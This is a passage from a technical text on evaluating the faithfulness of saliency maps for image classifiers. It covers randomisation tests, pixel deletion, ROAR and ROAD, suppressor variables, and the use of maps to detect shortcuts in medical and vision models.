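The test also requires more change than a faithful map should show. The lower layers keep their trained weights until last, and if they don't respond to a pixel, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must keep that pixel at 0. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both before and after. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activity past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation were still correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong for either network.

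The result also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's map may show the digit. They removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. Guided Backpropagation then produced clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one.

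Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The criticisms support a narrower rule, that a map gives no information about what this network learned if it stays the same when every weight is random and the output has changed. Smaller differences in similarity are not a sound basis for ranking methods.

Two recent results show why the number of randomised layers matters. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised a classifier from the top down and compared maps of 40 apple images. With the classifier layer and the last feature block randomised, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.81 for SmoothGrad and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. But most of the network was still trained at that point, and SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.26 once every layer was random. *Hidden Monotonicity*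 (2026) reports a more worrying result for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the SplitLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, so they couldn't be used to tell a trained classifier from a random one on top of the same features.

In its main table, *Playing the network backward* compares maps only after randomising every layer, and it leaves out a common measure of visual similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. LIME and Kernel SHAP produced constant maps because the random network's output no longer depended on the superpixels. The paper counts their similarity as 0, which is fair because a constant map was correct in this case.

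### Random networks as a control group

One random network can't show how much similarity to expect by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, therefore randomised a model with five different seeds. It compared the random models' Integrated Gradients maps with the trained model's maps and with one another. The random models' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's, which is better evidence than a low correlation between trained and random maps alone.

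*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such controls routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on random networks as well and calculating

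p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. Suppose a developer reports that 60% of a map's relevance falls on the obstacle, as evidence that the network has learned to look there. If none of 20 random networks reaches 60%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, p is 0.095. Five random networks can't give a value below 0.167, however clear the difference.

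An experiment on BERT, a language network, shows how much the control can matter. A simple classifier using the activity in any of BERT's layers predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would. However, no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks.

The quantity tested has to match the claim. Comparing a trained network with random ones is better suited to claims about what the network has learned than to claims that a method is accurate. For relevance maps, the paper suggests testing the correlation between a map's values and the actual effects of changing the pixels. In a linear classifier, gradient times input equals the effect of blacking out each pixel, whether the weights are trained or random. Every random network would therefore score as well as the trained one, and the p-value would be 1 even though the map is perfectly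 faithful.

### Deleting pixels in order of relevance

A more direct check is to delete the pixels a map ranks highest and see how far the score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the squares with random values, most relevant first. This is known as pixel flipping or region perturbation. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

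AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (S(x) − S(xₖ))

Here xₖ is the image after k deletions, k runs from 0 to L, and the result is averaged over all images. A larger value means the score fell sooner. The researchers deleted 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, from each of 5,040 images in each of three collections. LRP scored highest on all three collections, and the plain gradient did worse than a random order on one of them.

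Batra's dog score shows that the choice of test partly explains this. Suppose the program blacks out one pixel at a time:

| Order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 437.9, 137.6, 53.6, 3.2, 3.2 | 310.8 |
| Plain gradient | 437.9, 387.5, 303.5, 3.2, 3.2 | 210.8 |

Both maps are exactly right for this classifier. The plain gradient scores lower because it describes the effect of small changes, and deleting a pixel is a large change. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity maps address a slightly different problem.

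Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two related curves. The deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels are removed, most relevant first, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve tracks the probability as pixels are restored in the same order to a baseline such as a blurred image, so a larger area is better.

All these tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so a map of (0.9, 0.1) gets the same result as one of (0.51, 0.49), and the tests don't penalise a map whose values add up to twice the score. The result also depends on the network. At (1, 1), either order of deletion gives an AOPC of 0.67 for AND and 0.33 for OR, so a higher value for one network doesn't mean its map is better.

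### Retraining after the deletions

As the tests with black patches showed, a network may fail on altered images even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

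The ROAR test (RemOve And Retrain) computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the most relevant pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better map should make the accuracy fall further.

On three large photo datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single gradient map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

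ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five deletion levels, which makes 25 training runs per method for each dataset. ROAD (Remove and Debias), from 2022, avoids retraining by filling deleted pixels with slightly noisy estimates based on their neighbours, so that the original network can classify the result.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the map describes. Suppose two pixels always match and the deployed network uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first pixel, but when ROAR deletes it, the retrained network can get the same information from the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy is gone, and recommend testing several levels of deletion.

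ROAR and ROAD also favour blurred maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph without using a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network was right 71% of the time after they deleted scattered random pixels, but only 28% of the time after they deleted one random rectangle, because the missing content could no longer be inferred from neighbouring pixels.

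Blurring the maps from ordinary methods improved their ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and their ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the network, since the blurring program uses only the map. The improvement weakens the evidence for methods that highlight compact areas, such as H-Sets, which had only a narrow lead over Integrated Gradients on ROAD for bird photographs. A fair comparison would blur both methods' maps equally.

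### A breast MRI classifier and four ways to delete

The replacement for a deleted region can decide whether a test finds anything at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 116 test scans and deleted the most relevant patches in steps of 5%. They replaced each patch with black, white or the scan's lowest value, or blocked it inside the transformer's attention so that it played no part in the calculation. These are the areas under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better:

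| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest value | Blocked in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With blocked patches, every method clearly beats a random order. The black value was far outside the range of any real scan, so blacking out almost any patch disrupted the classifier. An assessor who saw only the first column would wrongly conclude that none of the maps contained useful information.

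Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the test. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with class gradients, led on the first 30% of deletions, and Grad-CAM led on insertion. But the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so this is weak evidence of a real change in rank.

Pure attention maps are the same for every class, so they are also at a disadvantage against maps made for one class when the test follows that class's probability. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area (lower is better) then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413, which shows that much of its earlier lead came from using class-specific maps.

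A map's appearance did not reliably predict its score. In one malignant case, every class-specific map marked the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed widely. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, and the study covered one task and one type of network, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other tasks or networks.

### Heat maps over detectors of AI-made images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found that the ranking can also depend on the network. They built detectors for AI-made photographs in marketplace reviews, where people use fake pictures to claim refunds. Because a rejected customer may appeal, the researchers wanted to know whether a heat map could support the detector's verdict.

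Their first model seemed almost perfect, but it mostly recognised file formats, because the real photographs were WebP files and the AI-made images were JPEGs. They first tried re-encoding only the AI-made images, but the new detector then missed about three quarters of the AI-made files in their original format. Giving both classes the same final encoding worked much better.

Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with a random one by blurring the highlighted regions and measuring the fall in the detector's score. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre and an edge detector, were controls made without using the detector being tested. A map passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the random map was above zero.

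On the badly repaired detector, no map passed. It called 96 of 100 locally edited photographs real, so there was almost no positive evidence to explain. On the better detector, 12 maps passed on 200 edited photographs and eight passed on 60 fully AI-made ones. The table shows some of the results, with passes in bold:

| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, AI-made | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
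| Random | – | – | 0.170 |
| Blob in the centre | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge detector | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | **+0.176** | **+0.113** | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | **+0.159** | **+0.078** | 0.360 |
| Integrated Gradients | **+0.119** | **+0.069** | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |

Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the breast scans, but it and two of its variants failed here. The centre blob overlapped with the edited region far better than occlusion did, because edits tend to be near the middle, but the blob still failed the deletion test. A developer who reported only the overlap would give a good score to a map that contains no information about the detector.

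Occlusion's advantage may be partly circular, since the method and the test both used blur. On the badly repaired detector, when the test replaced pixels with the average colour instead of blurring them, the sign of the advantage reversed for a family of superpixel methods. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat this on the better detector, so its ranking has been tested only with blur. They state that they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation, because a map that passes has passed only one test.

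Some methods in the study also failed in ways that average scores don't show. RISE had the largest advantage on the edited photographs, +0.177, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive relevance. Another method, by Chefer and colleagues, returned a blank map for every image because the software didn't supply the attention gradients it needed. An assessor should therefore ask how many maps were blank or invalid.

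### Planting a known answer

Unlike deletion tests, a purpose-built task can let researchers compare a map with a known correct one. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The correct maps for the same image therefore differ between the two networks. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network.

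They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. The trained network's maps covered the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both. This is stronger evidence than a map that highlights an object in the middle of a photograph, because an edge detector would have marked both halves.

Such tests assume that the network learned what the designer intended. High accuracy makes this likely if no other clue can produce it, but if the network used a clue the designer hadn't noticed, a correct map would look wrong. More realistic data make it less certain what a correct map should show. Kuturin and colleagues knew which region they had asked an editing tool to change, but with one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region.

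A test with a planted answer also uses a substitute network. An assessor who relies on the test has to assume that the method works equally well on the deployed network, which is more plausible if the two networks have the same architecture and similar tasks.

### When a faithful map marks a pixel that says nothing about the label

Some pixels help a network without containing any information about the label. Suppose that the label is a signal of +1 for an obstacle and −1 for a clear road, and that an obstacle detector receives two pixel values:

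x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Pixel 2 is called a suppressor variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of a background area that records the lighting. By itself, such an area carries no information about the object, but it helps the network correct the pixels that do.

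The plain gradient is always (1, −1), so it marks both pixels equally. With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give x₁ and −x₂:

| Signal | Noise | Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Score | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, −3) |
| +1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | (−2, 3) |

In the second row, all the evidence for an obstacle seems to come from pixel 2, and the pixel that contains the signal seems to be evidence against an obstacle.

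Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, regard this as a defect of the maps, because people who use maps to find features associated with the label would wrongly conclude that pixel 2 is one. The paper lists LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and common versions of SHAP among the methods that mark suppressors. A few methods, such as PatternAttribution, give pixel 2 a relevance of zero in this example because they account for how the pixels vary together. But Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that these methods either don't apply to nonlinear models or have performed poorly on nonlinear data.

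They also object that deletion tests give better scores to maps that make the supposed error. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. With both pixels, the classifier is always right. Setting pixel 2 to 0 lowers its accuracy to 63%, and retraining can't improve on that. Pixel flipping and ROAR would therefore both confirm that pixel 2 matters, although a classifier given only pixel 2 would do no better than chance.

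The map can also be considered correct. Samek and colleagues write that a heat map always represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition. This network does use pixel 2, and a map that left it dark would hide a way for the detector to fail. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that the pixel becomes informative once x₁ is known, because x₂ then shows how much of x₁ is noise. If x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3, the signal must be +1.

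The two sides disagree about what a map is for. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody could change pixel 2 alone, because a change in the lighting would alter both pixels and leave the score the same. They are right about lighting, but a camera fault can change pixel 2 alone. If pixel 2 fails, the detector loses the correction and starts making mistakes. A safety assessor should therefore read the map as showing what the network uses, as long as nobody treats a bright pixel as evidence about the label. A simple precaution is to report how well each highlighted region predicts the label by itself. A region that the network depends on but that predicts nothing alone may be a suppressor, or may matter only in combination with others.

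### Comparing several methods

Running several methods on the same image takes little effort, and rank correlation is a simple measure of how much the resulting maps disagree. Another common measure is the share of the top 10% of pixels in one map that are also in the top 10% of another, which should be compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Two methods can produce different maps without either map being wrong. For Batra's dog score, the plain gradient ranks the pixels in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, and gradient times input ranks them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank correlation is only 0.2, although both maps are exact. Disagreement is a warning only when the methods are meant to compute the same quantity, such as two estimates of the same Shapley values.

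Agreement between methods can also mislead, because methods share faults. Gradient times input and LRP's basic rule always agree in a ReLU network, and both produce a blank map for OR at (1, 1). Two methods that use different information, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion, provide a better cross-check.

A faithfulness score may not settle a disagreement between two maps. On the breast scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both had a deletion score of 0.336 with blocked patches, but their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one. For a developer, this means showing both maps and naming the methods before seeing the results.

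### What complete and linear maps cannot tell

Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions about a network, however carefully a developer tests them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves, if the network may come from a moderately rich class of models. A method is linear, roughly, if the map for a sum of functions is the sum of their maps.

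Two networks with a single pixel show the core of the problem:

STEADY = x

TURNING = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.25)

At x = 0.5, STEADY and TURNING both score 0.5, and both score 0 on a black image. Completeness therefore forces every such method to give the pixel a relevance of 0.5 in both cases. But if the pixel brightens to 0.6, STEADY's score rises to 0.6 and TURNING's falls to 0.4.

Suppose an assessor sees only the map and has to say whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. Both networks have the same map, so an assessor who answers "yes" with probability p for one must do the same for the other. The answer is then right with probability p for STEADY and 1 − p for TURNING, which averages to 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The problem extends to larger images because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear. A developer could add either function to the score of a bigger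 network, and the map would change by the same amount.

The result doesn't hold if the assessor knows that the network is linear, because TURNING is then impossible and the map gives the right answer. The theorem also describes the worst case. A complete map may still be a good guide to a particular network, but the developer would need separate evidence for that. Finally, some questions are about the same difference that a complete map divides up, such as the effect of a dead pixel when the damaged image is the baseline.

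Methods that aren't complete can also avoid this problem. The plain gradient is +1 for STEADY and −1 for TURNING, which correctly describes the effect of a slight change, though it still misses saturation. Bilodeau and colleagues note that once the assessor has stated the question precisely, running the network repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method. Here, one run at 0.5 and another at 0.6 are enough.

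## Using maps to look for faults

Relevance maps are most useful before anyone knows what fault to look for. Once someone suspects a particular fault, they can test for it by running the network on two chosen images. Maps have their best record in finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Ordinary accuracy tests seldom expose shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same features.

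### The horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear classifier. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, the two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

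The researchers then made maps with LRP. The network's maps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark that nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

To check, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they erased the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Erasing the watermark hardly changed the neural network's output.

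### Sorting the maps by computer

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and a person may overlook a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. The program computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells and links it to the maps most like it. It records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and computes

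L = D − W

where D lists the number of links of each map along its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers computed from the table, indicate how many groups there are. If no links run between the groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

Suppose that two of four maps are bright in the corner and two in the middle, and that each map is linked only to the other one like it. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean that there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Groups in real data usually overlap a little, so the program looks for a jump rather than counting zeros.

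SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. The maps in one group marked horses and riders, and those in another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups marked the watermark, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same analysis found only one group when applied to the photographs instead of the maps.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. A small group of its aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. This produced plain blue strips around a plane in flight. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

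The method compares maps position by position, so it works best when a shortcut appears in the same place in every image. If a watermark appeared in a different place in each photograph, the maps highlighting it might not form a group.

### From a bright patch to an established fault

These cases suggest a working procedure:

1. Compute maps for many images of a class, including misclassified ones, with the same method and settings throughout.
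2. Cluster the maps and inspect images from every group, however small.
3. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "plain strips at the border raise the aeroplane score".
4. Alter the suspected feature and leave the rest of the image alone.
5. Measure the change in the output over many images, and compare it with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere.

A bright patch on a heat map only suggests a fault, because the map may be wrong or the network may not need the feature the patch marks. Establishing the fault requires altering that feature and measuring the effect on the network's output.

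In the aeroplane photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the repeated border pixels in several ways, and every replacement lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue strips lowered it much less than strips of a random colour. In photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger with strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the maps.

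The alteration should go in both directions, as it did with the horse watermark. Suppose that pixel 1 of the AND and OR detectors shows the obstacle, and that pixel 2 shows a tag that happened to accompany obstacles in the training images:

| Alteration | AND score | OR score |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the tag from an obstacle image, (1, 1) to (1, 0) | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Paste the tag onto an empty road, (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

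Erasing the tag reveals AND's fault, a missed obstacle, and pasting it reveals OR's, a false alarm. In each test, the other network looks sound. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the tag a relevance of 0.5 in both networks at (1, 1), so an assessor reading the map would be right to suspect the tag but couldn't tell which failure to expect.

Changing only one feature matters because features often occur together. In PASCAL VOC, horse photographs with hurdles also tended to show the horse from the front in mid-jump. Both classifiers did better on these photographs, which could be due to the hurdles or to the view of the horse. The maps suggest that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles and the neural network used the horse and rider. Erasing only the hurdles would test this.

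### Marks outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on confounding factors, features that correlate with the disease in the data but are not signs of it. The first clue was that the networks performed worse on X-rays from new sources.

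The researchers then used maps to look for the cause. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, the maps often emphasised image corners, the diaphragm and laterality tokens (markers that show which side of the body is which), sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that some maps did highlight medically relevant areas. DeGrave and Janizek therefore also edited X-rays by hand and used generative models to transform them.

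The way researchers assembled the data made such shortcuts likely. For example, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays, all taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Any difference in equipment or labelling between the two collections could help a network predict the diagnosis.

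Some differences of this kind may not leave a bright patch on a map, for example if a scanner slightly changes the whole image. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) varied how much pneumonia rates differed between hospital systems. The larger the difference, the more the networks relied on it and the worse they did on outside data. The paper warns that the same could happen within one hospital if intensive-care patients and outpatients go through different scanners.

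Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. Of these maps, 93 focused at least partly on the lung or chest region, and nine showed visible attention to artefacts. An assessor should treat those nine maps as leads and edit the artefacts out of the X-rays to see whether the network's output changes. All 100 maps came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review provides no evidence about maps for misclassified ones.

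### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these cases, a person had to recognise a bright area as suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help someone who does not already suspect the shortcut. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they planted a shortcut linked to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

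A network counted as using a shortcut if adding the feature to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class. It counted as normal if the rate was below 10% for every shortcut and class. The researchers then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical:

| Task | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
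|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds | Uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but also when the network ignored it, so a bright tag can be a false alarm. This is another reason to edit the image before reporting a fault. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient was closer to the ideal map for the normal network than for the one with the shortcut. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

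A user who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On untagged images of hands, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. On their scale, values below 0.4 mean that the maps looked quite different, so the maps from those three methods may contain some information about the shortcut. But an assessor usually has only one network, and can't tell from its maps how a normal network's maps would look.

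*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Both positions can be true if a program can find differences between the maps that a person would not recognise as signs of a fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group that did reject it, with a median rating of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds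 to a concept the user has defined.

### When maps and radiologists disagree

Another way to look for faults is to compare a map with the area an expert would mark. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues did this for seven widely used methods and ten conditions diagnosed from chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the conditions.

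*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) still found a large gap between radiologists and heat maps. It used 520 findings from Stanford Hospital X-rays that had both a reference outline and a point chosen by radiologists. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. Grad-CAM's brightest point did so in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

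As with the brain tumours, a miss may come from a poor map or from a network that relied on something outside the marked area. In a chest X-ray, the network could be relying on a shortcut, such as a marker outside the lungs.

The results for the two networks suggest different explanations. For DenseNet-121, the hit rate on the Stanford X-rays was 54.1% over all the findings radiologists had outlined and 68.7% over those the network had detected, as we would expect if its correct detections depend on the diseased area. For the transformer, counting only detected findings lowered the rate from 36.8% to 15.1%. Here Grad-CAM itself is suspect, because its results agreed poorly with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed much better with each other.

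The size of the target matters as well. With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital but 5.3% of thickened lung linings, which are far smaller targets, at another. To find out which explanation applies in a particular case, an assessor can cover the area the radiologist marked, then the area the map highlighted, and compare how much the model's score changes.

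### Whether a map warns of a wrong answer

Developers often show a map beside each prediction so that users will notice when the network has relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps contain such a warning. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

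For each decision, they computed how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest. This is the share of relevance inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers, so an even map scores 1. They compared this with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the probability that a correct report from DenseNet-121 ranks above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance:

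| Hospital | Map concentration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps' concentration on the chest helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and even there confidence worked better. Adding the maps to an error detector that already used confidence and agreement between predictions on altered copies of the image improved it almost not at all. The largest improvement compatible with the data was about 0.01. In Hanoi, adding the maps made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. It had learned that reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, which was true at the NIH, but in Hanoi such reports were less likely to be wrong.

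Part of the explanation is that some of these networks, including DenseNet-121, average the last feature maps over the whole image before the final layer. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a class activation map is then an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision.

These results concern one summary number per map, and a doctor might notice something that it misses. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study in 2022 and 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. About half of the clinicians saw image explanations with the AI's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one:

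| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians could see signs of the bias.

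Later evidence is mixed and mostly weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only 15.7% of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one study it covered, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both AI predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not significant.

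*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a clearer gain, from 96.7% to 99.9%, when three radiologists used Grad-CAM maps. But they read every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing each scan twice.

### Automated tests and monitoring

Developers can also check maps automatically whenever they retrain a network. Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues proposed this in *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021), after examining a network for a camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. The network sorted images into pedestrians, dog walkers, cyclists and empty scenes, with 80% accuracy on 110 daytime test images.

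The network labelled a pedestrian as a cyclist with 93% confidence at night, outside the conditions it was designed for. The map was bright along the whole kerb. The researchers went back to the training images and found that several pictures of cyclists showed a dark puddle at the kerb. They suggest that the network mistook sharp night-time shadows for the puddle. An assessor could test this by painting a puddle into an empty scene.

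Borg and colleagues planned to automate the search by comparing the bright pixels with boxes drawn around the people and bicycles. They also averaged the maps over the whole test set and found a bright area in the top right corner, but nothing in the training images explained it. A program that flags every such area will raise false alarms, and a threshold high enough to avoid them may miss a real shortcut. The results from the three X-ray sites also make it doubtful that comparing maps with boxes can identify individual errors. The method is better suited to comparing successive versions of a network on the same images, where a sudden shift of bright pixels towards the background would be worth investigating.

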